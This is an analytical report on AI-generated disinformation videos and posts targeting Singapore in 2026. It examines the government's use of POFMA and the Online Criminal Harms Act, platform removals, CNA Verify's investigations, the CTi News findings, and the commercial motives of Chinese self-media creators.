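The ministry answered the questions about education that day but not the one about POFMA. In Teo (2026), *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, the minister described the publicly funded newsrooms as "indispensable in countering misinformation". She said they reached more than 90% of Singaporeans and that CNA would set up a digital verification team. The debate then ran out of time, so members from both sides could not ask follow-up questions, according to The Online Citizen.

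In a separate written answer to the MP Choo Pei Ling that day, MDDI (2026) said POFMA allowed the government to correct AI-generated falsehoods and "counteract coordinated inauthentic behaviour". CNA had just reported signs of such behaviour.

In a formal question about the clip of 17 January, Fawzi asked why there had been no correction direction and whether anyone would investigate the source. The question was meant for an oral reply on 5 March, but MDDI answered in writing, so again no one could ask follow-up questions in the chamber.

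The ministry had three reasons for not issuing correction directions: Singaporeans and other residents would clearly see that the storylines were invented, Lianhe Zaobao and CNA had already reported the government's statement, and YouTube had removed most of the videos and accounts that the ministry knew about for breaking its rules on "misinformation and spam". On the source of the videos, the ministry said only that it would work with platforms to "review and investigate" them, and it did not promise to publish its findings.

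Sylvia Lim, another Workers' Party MP, later asked whether the government tested fake videos on vulnerable groups before concluding that they were too obviously fabricated to need a POFMA order. MDDI (2026) replied in writing on 6 May that it weighed a range of factors and that no single one was decisive. It accepted that some people were less confident at telling fact from falsehood online. It did not say whether it had run such a test, which suggests that it had none to cite.

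Lim also asked how much public confusion would justify using the Online Criminal Harms Act, passed in 2023. The ministry explained that using the law requires suspicion of certain crimes, or of preparations for a scam or cyberattack. Public confusion alone is not enough, so the law is of little use against a false story about a cabinet feud unless the video is part of a fraud.

### How well the three reasons hold up

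The claim that residents would see through the stories has little evidence behind it, as the surveys of deepfake detection show. It also fits poorly with POFMA, which requires a false statement of fact and a public interest in acting, but not proof that anyone believed the statement. The more obviously invented a story is, the more easily it meets the first condition. The government may still reasonably decide that a falsehood nobody believes does too little harm to justify an order, but that argument depends on knowing what people believe.

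The ministry called the claims "wholly fabricated and outlandish", according to The Online Citizen. Its statement in the press probably helped people who read Lianhe Zaobao or CNA, but someone who watches a YouTube video about Wong's fall may never see a newspaper's report about it. Under POFMA, the government can issue a targeted correction direction, which requires a platform to send a correction to all its users who accessed the falsehood. This would have reached the videos' viewers even if they didn't follow the news.

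YouTube's removals are the most persuasive reason for not issuing a correction order, but they do not explain the delay before them. MDDI knew about the accounts by 5 February, and new videos were still appearing when CNA published almost three weeks later. The ministry counted only the videos and accounts "that we were aware of", so its statement could be true even if some of those, and any number of others, remained online. In the same answer, the ministry admitted that similar videos had come back.

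YouTube's own statement mentioned spam and deceptive practices but not misinformation. The company may have given the ministry a fuller explanation than it gave CNA. But if it acted only on spam, it didn't have to judge whether the stories were false, and the ministry's wording makes the removals sound more like a judgment about the content than they were.

### The dispute over POFMA's purpose and record

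The Online Citizen argued that the decision conflicted with the reasons ministers gave for the law in 2019. By its account, K. Shanmugam, then law minister, told Parliament that the bill was aimed mainly at large technology platforms and at threats such as bots, trolls, fake accounts and foreign states operating on an industrial scale. Edwin Tong, then his deputy at the law ministry, said most of the bill's powers were designed for platforms and coordinated bad actors.

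The Wong videos match much of that description, but The Online Citizen overstates this by saying that the case "fits squarely", since it is unknown whether a foreign state was involved. POFMA also lets ministers choose when to act. The speeches do not show that the government had to use the law here, but they make it fair to expect a fuller explanation of why it did not.

The outlet's figures for how often the government had used the law are close to the official ones in the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 31 Mar 2026* (2026), which covers a few more weeks.

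| Type of action | The Online Citizen, early March 2026 | POFMA Office, to 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 89 | 92 |
| Correction directions | 143 | 146 |
| Targeted correction directions | 39 | 39 |
| General correction directions | 5 | 5 |
| Account restriction directions | Not given | 0 |
| Disabling directions | Not given | 0 |

The two rows of zeros support the outlet's argument better than anything it printed. In more than six years, the government had never issued an account restriction direction under POFMA, the order designed for bots and inauthentic accounts, including those engaged in coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It had also never issued a disabling direction, which requires a platform to block a falsehood for users in Singapore. The 2024 order against Guo Wengui's network restricted accounts, but under the foreign interference law. However, the government was used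 to giving orders to platforms, having issued 39 targeted correction directions.

The Online Citizen also claimed that the "overwhelming majority" of cases involved politicians, independent media and activists. This is harder to check because the POFMA Office's table does not sort cases by recipient, though it does show that 21 of the 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023 concerned Covid-19. The Straits Times' *Five years of Pofma* (2024) counted 44 orders about Covid-19, 11 about the Ridout Road affair (a controversy over ministers' rented homes) and ten about a disputed claim that the government planned for a population of 10 million. These counts by topic do not show who received the orders. An order about Covid-19 might have gone to a politician, a news site or an ordinary Facebook user.

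The government had issued 24 correction directions to The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages by late March 2026, according to a joint statement by MDDI (2026) and the Ministry of Law. That is about one in six of all the directions in the official table. The outlet challenged three of the 24 in court and lost each time.

The Online Citizen has a stake in how people see the law because the government has twice made its website a "declared online location", in 2023 and 2025. This status applies to sites that repeatedly carry falsehoods covered by POFMA orders. Such a site must display a warning, and its operator may not profit from it. MDDI's *The Online Citizen's (TOC) Alternate Website and Heidoh's Website made Declared Online* (2026) records a third declaration, which took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers an alternate website and a sister site called Heidoh. The ministry accused the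 operator of using the new sites to get around the restrictions. This history is a reason to check the outlet's claims, as is the wrong start date it gave for the videos in the same article, but neither makes its POFMA figures wrong. The ministry is the outlet's opponent in the dispute and is no more neutral.

The government's reasoning in the March statement is hard to reconcile with its answer to Fawzi less than three weeks earlier. It ordered The Online Citizen to print a correction in The Straits Times because falsehoods spread into offline conversation and can influence people who never saw the original post. A rumour that the prime minister is about to resign can spread the same way. The cases differ, since The Online Citizen has a known operator and a local readership, and its reports were presumably more believable to Singaporeans than an anonymous video about a palace coup. But if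 offline spread justifies a notice in the national newspaper, it should carry at least some weight in deciding whether to correct the videos.

### Why the government might still have been right

There are better arguments for issuing no correction order than the ones the government gave Parliament. News outlets report on POFMA orders, and their reports repeat the rumour. By Teo's figure, the publicly funded newsrooms reach more than nine in ten Singaporeans, while only thousands or tens of thousands of people in Singapore may have seen the videos. A correction in January could easily have introduced the story to many more people than the videos had.

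This argument was much weaker by early March, because CNA and Lianhe Zaobao had already described the videos to their large audiences, with the ministry's cooperation. A notice shown only to people who had watched a video would have added little publicity on YouTube, though the press would probably have covered the order.

The uploaders are anonymous and could ignore an ordinary correction direction, so it makes sense not to send them one. Their anonymity is a weak reason to avoid POFMA altogether, though, because its targeted correction, disabling and account restriction directions go to the platform.

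The number of videos is a more serious difficulty. Officials would have to identify the false statements in each one, and the operators could replace a video faster than officials could draft an order. A disabling direction can also require some platforms to block identical copies, which would help where channels had reused the same video, but less where they had told the same story with a different script.

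YouTube's own rules also allowed broader action than the law did. A correction direction leaves a video online with a notice attached, and a disabling direction blocks it only in Singapore. When YouTube terminates a channel, it removes all the channel's videos worldwide, including those nobody has examined yet. If the government wanted fewer people to see the stories, asking YouTube to close the channels was probably the better method.

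A correction order would also be politically risky. Benjamin Ang of RSIS sees a risk that official corrections will be presented as government suppression, and that would be especially easy to do with an order protecting the prime minister's reputation. Critics who think ministers use POFMA too freely should also be cautious about demanding its use here.

These arguments support relying on YouTube for removals, but they do not explain why people who had already watched the videos received no correction. The government could have asked YouTube to notify those viewers in early February and then let it close the channels. That would have taken more work and attracted some publicity, but it would have given those viewers a correction, which closing the channels could not do.

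The government did issue blocking orders in 2026. According to Hamzah (2026), in *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space*, it blocked 14 posts, most of them in Chinese, that suggested Indians were overrunning Singapore.

### Moderation and corrections outside English

Ang thinks the videos' language helped them avoid removal. In his commentary for RSIS, he argues that platforms' automatic filters are worse at catching slang, nuance and cultural context in languages other than English, and that the companies lack local experts who can tell real political debate from coordinated fakes. He cites research in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review showing that most monitoring and debunking happens in the languages of rich Western countries.

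The argument is plausible, but this case supports it only weakly. Ang's example of a platform with weak filters is Meta, whereas CNA's videos were on YouTube. YouTube closed channels after someone flagged them, which suggests that its own systems had missed them or had not acted. The same happened with the English-language Shadow Play network, where YouTube removed channels only after ASPI reported them. A fair test would compare how long similar spam videos in English and Mandarin stay online before YouTube acts, but nobody has published one for this case.

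Ang's point about corrections is stronger. He argues that a dry official press release in English is a poor match for an exciting video in Mandarin. Even if viewers see the correction, it can reinforce the idea that an English-speaking elite ignores or silences everyone else. A false video about the cabinet could then deepen a social division, whether or not viewers believed it.

The government did communicate in Mandarin, however, since its first known statement about the videos went to Lianhe Zaobao. MDDI has also pointed out that Mediacorp and SPH Media produce journalism in all four official languages. That answers the complaint that accurate news is unavailable in Mandarin, but it does less for people who get their news from YouTube channels instead.

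Teo's budget speech is a small example of the problem. She began in Mandarin with a story about her 83-year-old mother shopping online, then discussed the promise and risks of AI in general, still in Mandarin. She was speaking English by the time she turned to disinformation and how the country was countering it. Chinese-language media could translate those remarks, but listeners who relied on the Mandarin portion would not have heard them.

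Ang proposes two main remedies. The first is to monitor and check claims in more languages, using multilingual AI models developed in Asia and people who understand how a story will sound to a particular community. The models would flag sensational rhetoric as soon as it appeared. This would probably produce many false alarms, since plenty of honest commentary is sensational, and miss false stories that are told calmly. Scripts shared between channels would be a more reliable signal.

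His second remedy is to work with community figures who speak the language and whom their audience already trusts. They could rebut a false story on the platform where it was circulating, such as WhatsApp, WeChat or Telegram, and explain the tactics behind such videos before more appeared. Explaining the tactics doesn't require repeating any particular rumour, so it avoids some of the publicity that a rebuttal can give one. But these figures are useful because they seem independent. If the government recruited or paid them, the people most suspicious of official corrections might stop listening to them too.

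### Education and detection programmes

The government answered most questions about the videos by pointing to public education. Rahayu Mahzam, a minister of state at MDDI, replied to Fawzi on this point on 2 March. Singaporeans can use the Digital Skills for Life materials, which cover generative AI, misinformation, scams and deepfakes (Mahzam, 2026, *Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*). The National Library Board runs a programme called S.U.R.E. (Source, Understand, Research, Evaluate) and was preparing new materials and touring exhibitions on AI. Schools will teach AI skills and the technology's risks through an updated coding programme from 2027.

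Older people, the group Fawzi was most concerned about, can get help with digital skills at community centres. Mahzam's examples were booking medical appointments and mobile banking, which are useful but have little to do with judging a news video. In its May answer to Lim, the ministry mentioned generative AI workshops for seniors that cover AI-generated misinformation, which is closer to the problem.

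Of the four S.U.R.E. steps, checking the source is probably the most useful against the Wong videos. Even if the footage is real and the Mandarin fluent, a viewer can notice that the channel is new, names no journalists and has no known owner. Researching a claim on YouTube itself is riskier because of search poisoning.

Mahzam also described Langkah Digital, a programme for the Malay/Muslim community that had held 12 workshops and events for more than 400 people in about a month. Like Ang's proposal, it works through community organisations and volunteers, including an AI engineer who taught sessions at a mosque. But it aims to help people use AI with confidence, and even one moderately successful video reaches far more than 400 people.

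MDDI told Choo that it uses commercial and in-house detection tools and has set up the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety to improve them. Such tools can help find fake faces and cloned voices, but they are of very little use for checking a voice-over on old television footage, where someone still has to compare channels or check the story. CNA's reporters do some of that work. In a November letter from its editor-in-chief, CNA (2026) said its CNA Verify team's job is to investigate disinformation operations, especially those aimed at Singapore.

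There is little public evidence on whether the education works. In September 2026 the MP Terence Ho asked whether the government regularly surveyed people's ability to identify misinformation. MDDI (2026) replied that it tracks their confidence in assessing and verifying online information, by age group, but gave no results. Confidence is a poor measure of ability, as the Cyber Security Agency's deepfake test showed. A programme that made people more confident but no more accurate would look like a success in the ministry's surveys.

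## Further campaigns against Singapore, April to November 2026

Journalists and officials revealed six more cases between April and November 2026. Some of the material was as old as the videos about Wong. The TikTok accounts CNA described in July had been posting since October 2025, and CNA's sample of videos from CTi News, a Taiwanese broadcaster, begins in November 2025. Other false stories about Singapore were already circulating elsewhere when CNA counted nearly 300 YouTube videos in February.

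### Jack Ma's face on YouTube

On 21 April, Channel 8 broadcast a report on deepfakes of Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder. The report's headline, as listed by NUS Computing, described the videos as AI misinformation aimed at Singapore. A CNA investigation published on 28 July found about 260 fake Ma videos on YouTube, with more than 1 million views in total.

As with the Wong videos, a Chinese-language newsroom reported first, which fits Benjamin Ang's argument about monitoring mainly in English. However, the three-month gap may have little to do with language, since Channel 8 and CNA both belong to Mediacorp, and collecting and checking hundreds of videos takes time.

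CNA's headline gives the number of videos as about 260, while NUS Computing's summary of the same report gives over 300. CNA may have collected more than 300 fake Ma videos and found falsehoods about Singapore in about 260 of them. Its TikTok investigation, published two weeks earlier, similarly found over 550 videos, of which about 500 were false or misleading. Alternatively, the summary may be wrong. The figure of 260 is safer to cite because it comes from CNA, which counted the videos.

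These were deepfakes in the strict sense, unlike most of the Wong videos. They resemble the few February videos that used the likeness of Charlie Munger, another famous businessman whose opinion of an economy might influence viewers.

The fake Ma also praised Singapore. CNA described the videos as a blend of praise and falsehoods meant "to sow seeds of disinformation". Praise could serve that purpose by making viewers less likely to suspect the speaker of hostility. It could also be a way to keep Singaporeans watching. The mixture makes the total harder to interpret, because a mostly flattering video with one invented claim could count the same as a wholly hostile one.

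### The clips that called Singapore ungrateful

In May the South China Morning Post reported on Chinese-language videos in which different narrators berated Singapore over its treatment of China, calling the country ungrateful and too closely aligned with the United States. At least 40 such videos had spread since April on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, according to a summary in Ground News' *Deepfake videos accusing Singapore of favouring the US over China spread online*.

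The newspaper's reporters, Kolette Lim and Jean Iau, treated the clips as suspected deepfakes and put a question mark after "AI disinformation" in their headline. An aggregator that summarises news with a language model listed their article under a title that expressed no doubt, *AI deepfakes target Singapore in pro-China disinformation campaign*. The reporters were right to be cautious. Part of their evidence was that the speakers' words closely matched, which suggests a common script or copying but doesn't show that the speakers were synthetic. Real people can read the same script, as the American actors in Tani's article did.

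It is also unclear what in these clips was false. Whether Singapore owes China gratitude is a matter of opinion, and POFMA does not cover opinions. Any deception was about how many people seemed to hold that opinion. A viewer who sees several strangers make the same complaint may think it is widespread, when one person wrote all of it.

Many of the viewers were probably not Singaporean. Douyin serves mainland China, so clips there could damage Singapore's reputation among Chinese viewers without reaching Singaporean voters. WeChat has users in Singapore, but an order to block the clips for them would not stop people in China from watching.

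### Fourteen posts about Indians

On 6 June the Singapore police ordered Google, Meta and X to block users in Singapore from seeing 14 posts on YouTube, Facebook and X that suggested Indians were overrunning the country. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Disabling Directions under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) traces the posts to May, when commentary in Chinese began circulating about Singapore's supposed anxiety over its cultural identity. More inflammatory material soon followed.

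The ministry listed four narratives:

- Singapore's multiracial policy is a façade meant to appeal to Western values.
- The country owes its stability to its Chinese majority and not to that policy.
- A growing number of ethnic Indian politicians would favour Indian immigrants.
- Singapore's culture is fundamentally Chinese, and the government is "decoupling" from China while ignoring the threat of a growing Indian community.

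The posts supported these claims with genuine images of crowds in Little India and worshippers at a festival in Pagoda Street. The ministry thought the Little India footage probably came from a weekend, when migrant workers have their day off. Many of the Wong videos also paired real images with a misleading story. The posts used abusive language too, including a phrase that compared the growth of the Indian population to a "concentration of curry".

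The ministry said the content probably originated on a China-based platform before spreading to other platforms and websites. It also observed "deliberate efforts" to spread more of it in Singapore. But Edwin Tong, by then law minister, told reporters the same day that foreign internet users had probably produced it "organically" and that there was no evidence of a coordinated campaign by any government (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Doorstop by Mr Edwin Tong*, 2026).

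The two statements are compatible if unconnected people made the posts and others then chose to spread them. The Straits Times examined five of the accounts in an article that The Star carried as *Anti-Indian posts on Singapore* (2026). One page switched from harmless content to a claim that Indians were taking over Singapore, then published a food review an hour later. The newspaper compared this to foreign influence campaigns that attract followers with clickbait before introducing divisive messages. But someone running a page only for traffic might do the same, since angry posts also attract clicks.

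### Why the government blocked these posts

The police used the Online Criminal Harms Act against the June posts. The Act applies only to certain suspected offences, and the ministry and the police assessed that the posts had probably broken section 298A of the Penal Code, which prohibits knowingly promoting ill-will between racial groups. The government had issued no order against the February videos, and the main legal difference is that a false story about the prime minister's resignation does not promote ill-will of that kind.

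Other laws were less suited to the June posts. Most orders under FICA require a foreign principal, and Tong described foreigners posting of their own accord, which leaves no obvious principal. Several of the narratives were opinions or predictions, which POFMA does not cover. A minister could have corrected the suggestion that Indians were overrunning the country, but that would have started an argument about numbers. Indians made up about 9% of residents in the 2020 census, a figure that excludes migrant workers, some of whom probably appeared in the posts.

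The Online Citizen's *Public response to MHA's OCHA action on anti-Indian content* (2026) also noted that the police, unlike a minister who issues a POFMA correction, can have a post blocked without identifying what is false or giving the accurate version. The ministry did publish the narratives it objected to, along with a partial rebuttal, but people who had already seen the posts would have found the rebuttal only if they followed the news.

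Parliament discussed the posts on 7 July. Goh Pei Ming, a minister of state for home affairs, said they had attacked Singapore's foundations as a multiracial society and came from a foreign source, so firm action was imperative, Hamzah reported. Goh also extended Tong's finding, saying there was no evidence of a coordinated campaign by any particular government "or organisation", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigation findings on social media posts targeting Singapore’s Indian community* (2026).

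The argument about race is the stronger of Goh's two reasons. In March, MDDI had defended its inaction over the Wong videos by saying that residents would recognise the stories as invented. That defence is much weaker for racial abuse, which can hurt or frighten people even if they don't believe it. Posts claiming that Singapore is "overcrowded" with Indians, for example, could make an Indian family there feel less welcome.

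The foreign source is a less clear difference between the cases, because the government had not said where the February videos came from. It therefore could not cite a domestic origin to explain why it had left them to YouTube. On 6 June, a reporter reminded Tong that Singapore had seen similar AI-generated videos before, "seemingly from China". Tong replied that the government would keep monitoring and take further measures if necessary, but he did not compare the cases.

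Another reporter asked whether many people had seen the posts and, if not, whether the government was giving them publicity. Tong said it was "not just about traction" but gave no figure. Some of the reaction supports the reporter's worry. The Online Citizen found that public comments centred on immigration and jobs, the subjects the posts relied on. Iau, in *Singapore’s ban on anti-Indian posts exposes threat of race ‘weaponisation’*, quoted an analyst who said the posts tapped into unease about unemployment and played on existing prejudices. However, online commenters are not a representative sample, and the same concerns existed before the order.

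Wong's defence of the order would apply equally to the videos about him. Ng reported that when asked about the blocked posts on 8 June, Wong warned that it would be "impossible to hold a society together" if its members could not agree on basic facts.

Darryl David, a member of parliament, asked Goh whether the government was tracking possible coordinated efforts that it had not made public. Goh confirmed that it was and said some of the information was unsuitable for release, according to Tabla's *No Evidence That Online Posts Targeting Indian Community Were Coordinated Campaign*. Officials may therefore have findings about these cases that they have not published.

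Neo Kok Beng asked whether the laws were too reactive. Goh answered that they let the government be proactive by "going upstream", or acting before racial harmony suffered. By the time of the June order, however, the material had been spreading since May, and the order bound three American companies in Singapore but not the Chinese platform where the material had probably started. Neo also asked how effective the government's preventive programmes were. Goh described the programmes and said the laws had helped, but he offered no measure of their effect.

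### Women with borrowed faces on TikTok

In July CNA reported on at least 30 TikTok accounts that had published over 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026. More than 98% of the videos had a female presenter whose image was generated or altered with AI, or copied. Nearly 90% contained false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, and the videos drew more than 3 million views. Thairath's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026) gives the fullest account of the findings.

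One video claimed that Singapore's foreign minister had travelled to beg China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass Singapore's port. No such trip took place. The story resembles the February videos about a port in Hainan, which also portrayed Singapore's trade as dependent on a decision in China. Clips about Malaysia claimed that discrimination against Malaysian Chinese was holding back the country's development. Malaysia has long-standing policies that favour Malays and other indigenous groups, and people debate their economic cost, so a false detail in one of these clips would be harder to distinguish from ordinary political argument.

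The accounts reused scripts, voices and faces, and posted at similar times. CNA's evidence of common production is stronger here than in February. Two makers might copy the same script, but they are more likely to share a script, a synthetic voice and an artificial face if they use the same files. But Thairath says only that the accounts may come from a single producer. They could also belong to several customers who bought ready-made presenters from the same supplier.

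Researchers at Nanyang Technological University told CNA that repetition can lead people to doubt what the government tells them, and that such an operation need not aim to make them believe every story. The experiment by Dash and colleagues only weakly supports this. Its paraphrased posts did make their message seem more widely accepted, though, and 30 different-looking women telling one story might have the same effect.

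The researchers also advised people to stop relying on visual flaws and to look for the same message on several accounts, or for claims that no credible news source supports. The advice suits these videos well, but viewers can spot a repeated message only if they have seen more than one of the accounts. TikTok can compare all the accounts at once, which few viewers can do.

After CNA contacted TikTok about the videos, the company closed two accounts that CNA had given as examples, out of a network of at least 30. It cited its rules on deceptive behaviour, which cover manipulative operations, impersonation, spam and fake reviews. If the other accounts used the same faces and scripts, TikTok could have used those to find them.

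### The secret meeting and CNA Verify's first year

In November CNA covered a false story about a secret meeting with Singapore's ambassador to Indonesia. CNA's *Why Singapore is a prime target for disinformation campaigns* (2026) called the story the latest of several cases that its investigative team, CNA Verify, had examined.

A story about a secret meeting, like the rumour of a feud between Wong and Lee, is hard to disprove with public records or an official denial. The TikTok story about the foreign minister was riskier for its makers, because journalists usually know where a foreign minister has travelled.

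The day before, CNA's editor-in-chief had published a letter about the team's first year. In it, the editor-in-chief distinguished the team's work from ordinary fact-checking, which establishes whether a claim is true. An investigation into a disinformation operation also has to find out how accounts are connected and where their material came from. CNA's reports therefore count accounts, scripts and faces as well as falsehoods.

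If the "first year" is literal, the team began work in about November 2025, around the time the first videos about Wong appeared. If so, the number of cases reported in 2026 is a poor measure of how much hostile material was new, because a team looking for campaigns against Singapore will find some that would previously have gone unnoticed. Goh told Parliament in July that AI-enabled and inauthentic content had increased in recent years, but he gave no figures. He was answering Hany Soh, who had asked about the trend over three years in overseas posts that targeted parts of Singapore's community.

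### CTi News, a broadcaster with a name

On 30 November CNA Verify published its findings on CTi News. It had used AI to help analyse 370 videos published on five of the broadcaster's YouTube channels between November 2025 and September 2026. It found at least one false, misleading or unsubstantiated claim about Singapore, Wong or both in 186 of them, according to 薛 (2026), in *调查：台湾中天新闻186视频 涉传播新加坡不实讯息*, an article in Malaysia's Oriental Daily.

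In the clearest example, a CTi talk show falsely claimed on 28 December 2025 that Wong had given an interview to the Canadian broadcaster CBC a week earlier. According to the show, he had promised to support American limits on chip exports to China and to stop China from getting more chips through Singapore. The host read the details from a large board. CBC told CNA Verify that it had not interviewed Wong that day and had no record of such an interview. The Prime Minister's Office website had no record of one either.

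Another set of videos concerned the Singaporean troops who train in Taiwan under Project Starlight, a sensitive arrangement because China claims Taiwan as its territory. CTi presented one writer's commentary in Asia Times, an online publication, as Singapore's official position. After Singapore's defence ministry publicly clarified the matter, CTi still released six videos that omitted the clarification. One of them had a caption on screen for three minutes saying that Wong had decided to withdraw the troops, according to *星媒揭186支爭議影片 中天認疏漏下架* (施, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese portal Yam News.

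At least 50 of the 186 videos repeated inaccurate or unsupported claims that had already circulated on Chinese social media or among self-media, independent creators who earn money from traffic. Others started from a real event and added false details or an unsupported explanation of its causes. CNA's *Distorted ‘facts’, personal attacks* (2026) includes both kinds in its total of over 180, so CTi did not take all of them from China.

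The 370 videos from five channels over 11 months average about seven a month per channel, far fewer than a news broadcaster normally publishes. CNA must have selected them, presumably because they mentioned Singapore, so the finding does not mean that half of CTi's output is unreliable. Counting any video with one unsubstantiated claim is also a strict standard for talk shows, where guests routinely speculate. A video with a single loose remark about Wong's motives would count the same as the one with the invented interview.

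CTi replied on 1 December. 施 reports that the broadcaster admitted lapses in relaying and checking the material about the interview and the chips, removed the videos concerned and said it was reviewing its editorial procedures. It defended its coverage of Project Starlight, pointing out that the programme had named its foreign source, but promised to separate news from expert commentary more clearly in its titles. It also argued that varied commentary on international affairs was different from false information.

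That argument is partly convincing for the talk-show speculation in CNA's total. It does not apply to the invented interview, which CTi did not try to defend, and it barely applies to the caption about the troops. Naming Asia Times showed viewers where the commentary came from, but the caption presented a withdrawal as fact, not commentary, for three minutes.

CTi describes its mistakes as lapses in checking. If that is right, it broadcast misinformation, even where the person who invented the claim was spreading disinformation. The six videos that omitted the defence ministry's clarification are harder to attribute to carelessness, but partisan journalists also often leave out inconvenient denials.

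A broadcaster can make a rumour more believable than an anonymous channel can. Scholars said of the CTi videos that false stories seemed more credible when they appeared to come from an independent Taiwanese source, according to 台灣大紀元's *星媒揭中天假訊息傳播手法* (2026). The outlet is the Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times, which strongly opposes China's Communist Party and has its own reasons to criticise CTi. The point is still sound, because someone who doubts a claim on an unknown channel and searches for confirmation may find real journalists repeating it in a studio.

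CTi is also easier to hold to account because it operates under its own name. CNA could compare CTi's claims with what the people it cited had said, and CTi answered within a day because it had a reputation to protect. The owners of the February channels gave no such answer, and only YouTube could remove their videos.

### What recurs, and what copying can explain

The table sets the cases side by side. A dash marks a detail that is unconfirmed.

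| Case and date of report | Platform and material | Use of AI | Main claim | Views | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Jack Ma, April and July | YouTube, about 260 videos | Deepfakes of Ma | Falsehoods mixed with praise for Singapore | More than 1 million | — |
| "Ungrateful" clips, May | Douyin, WeChat and others, at least 40 videos | Suspected deepfakes | Singapore is ungrateful to China and too close to the United States | — | — |
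| Posts about Indians, June | YouTube, Facebook and X, 14 posts | — | Indians are overrunning Singapore | — | Police ordered platforms to block them in Singapore |
| AI-generated women, July | TikTok, over 550 videos on at least 30 accounts | Generated or altered presenters in nearly all | Singapore's fortunes depend on China | More than 3 million | TikTok closed two accounts |
| Ambassador story, November | — | — | A secret meeting with the ambassador to Indonesia | — | — |
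| CTi News, November | YouTube, 186 of 370 videos | None needed for its talk shows | Wong promised to help limit chip exports to China | — | CTi removed some videos and promised changes |

Singapore's position between China and the United States is the most persistent theme. The May clips accused the country of favouring Washington, and the June posts accused it of "decoupling" from China. The invented CBC interview had Wong promise to help enforce American export limits. Trade routes came up in the February videos and on TikTok. Wong was a main target only in February and in the CTi videos.

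The methods vary more. Different speakers use matching words in the February videos, the May clips and the TikTok accounts, but there are no reports of this in the June posts. The use of AI also varies. The June posts relied on genuine images of crowds, and a CTi host used only a board.

These similarities do not show that one operator was behind several of the cases. CTi is the best evidence against assuming so, because it repeated claims from Chinese social media in at least 50 videos and nobody has shown that it controlled the accounts where those claims began. The June posts also spread from one platform to others, and the government said there was no sign of central direction. The same themes would appear across many unrelated accounts if people copied whatever attracted viewers, or reacted separately to the same news about tariffs, chips or Taiwan.

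The same script, word for word, in two of these collections would be stronger evidence of a link, and a shared artificial face or the platforms' account records would be stronger still. CNA found matching scripts within its February sample and within the TikTok network, but it has not reported a match between the two. It presumably still has the material from both investigations, so it could compare the scripts without help from YouTube or TikTok.

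## Who made the videos and why

No official, platform or researcher has publicly named the makers of the February videos, so outsiders have had to reason from visible evidence such as the subtitles, the shared scripts and the choice of targets. Fang (2026), a consultancy director, wrote in June in *Threat of influence operations in Singapore is undefined but ever present* that the origins and motive of posts attacking Singaporean society were hard to discern, which is also true of these channels.

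### The explanations and who holds them

A government may have ordered or paid for the videos. The Online Citizen came closest to saying so when it wrote of "suspected foreign or well-funded backing", but it gave no source. In June, a reporter told Edwin Tong that similar videos were "seemingly from China", but the reporter was passing on an impression.

Benjamin Ang of RSIS lists three possible motives without choosing between them: political agendas, advertising revenue, and building a loyal audience to exploit later in financial scams. Private groups can also have political agendas. The Guo Wengui accounts, for example, promoted the cause of a businessman and his supporters.

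The Straits Times gives the fullest commercial explanation. Zachariah writes that independent creators in China are making posts that disparage Singapore, its politicians and its minorities. *Inside China's traffic-driven self-media commentary industry that turns clicks into yuan*, by her colleagues Kok and Yew (2026), explains how such creators earn a living. Both articles came after the June posts about Indians, and neither identifies who owns the YouTube channels that attacked Wong.

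The motives can also mix. ASPI's preliminary view was that a company might have run Shadow Play with some state direction, funding or encouragement. The link to a government can also be looser, with creators working only for money but choosing themes that a government tolerates or rewards. Nobody has publicly argued this about the Wong videos, but it is a natural inference from what Kok and Yew describe.

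### How self-media creators earn money

Self-media creators, known in Chinese as *zimeiti*, need a large audience before they can earn anything, according to Fang Kecheng, who studies the industry at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They then earn money from advertisements, online sales and virtual tips from viewers.

Competition among creators in China is intense. An industry association estimated in 2023 that the country had more than 1 billion creator accounts, and that live-streaming and short videos brought in almost 200 billion yuan (S$38 billion), an average of about S$38 an account. Many accounts are idle or belong to people who have several, and a few stars take much of the money, but the low average still helps explain why an ordinary creator might turn to sensational stories.

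Experts told Kok and Yew that current affairs commentators have a high-reward, low-risk formula of presenting China's development favourably and foreign countries as troubled, declining or inferior. Many creators cover one country after another in search of the next popular topic. They might gloat over Japanese carmakers one day and describe the hardships of an Indian heatwave the next.

Creators take little risk in covering foreign affairs because censors are more lenient about them. Fang Kecheng said the authorities tend not to block such content because it does not challenge the Chinese government. A creator whose post is removed loses its audience and income, so censorship can lead thousands of creators to choose the same foreign targets without anyone giving an order, and the result may look much like a coordinated campaign.

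This account fits the February stories about Singapore's decline, especially the one in which a Chinese port takes its trade. It explains less well why the stories were on YouTube, since self-media creators mainly want viewers in China, which blocks the site. Kok and Yew similarly note that it was unclear how or why the June posts had reached Facebook, YouTube and X.

There are at least two possible commercial explanations for the videos. Someone may have copied them from Chinese platforms to YouTube to earn money from them a second time, or the makers may have produced them for Mandarin speakers abroad from the start. Outsiders could test the first explanation by searching Douyin and Weibo for earlier copies of the scripts.

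### What a US$2 video has to earn

At the reported production cost of up to US$2, a video needs very few views to pay for itself. The break-even number of views is the cost divided by the income per thousand views, times 1,000. Income depends on where viewers live, how long they watch and how much advertisers will pay to reach them, so YouTube has no standard rate and the three rates below are illustrative. The last column assumes, as before, 3 million views across 300 videos.

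| Income per thousand views | Views needed to repay US$2 | Income from 10,000 views | Income from 3 million views |
|---|---|---|---|
| US$0.50 | 4,000 | US$5 | US$1,500 |
| US$1 | 2,000 | US$10 | US$3,000 |
| US$4 | 500 | US$40 | US$12,000 |

At US$1 per thousand views, 300 videos would bring in US$3,000 and cost US$600. The US$2,400 profit over three months is US$800 a month, which would be a useful income in many countries if it all went to one person. Split among 30 owners, it would be about US$27 a month each. The commercial explanation is therefore more plausible if a few people ran most of the channels, or if the videos about other countries earned much more.

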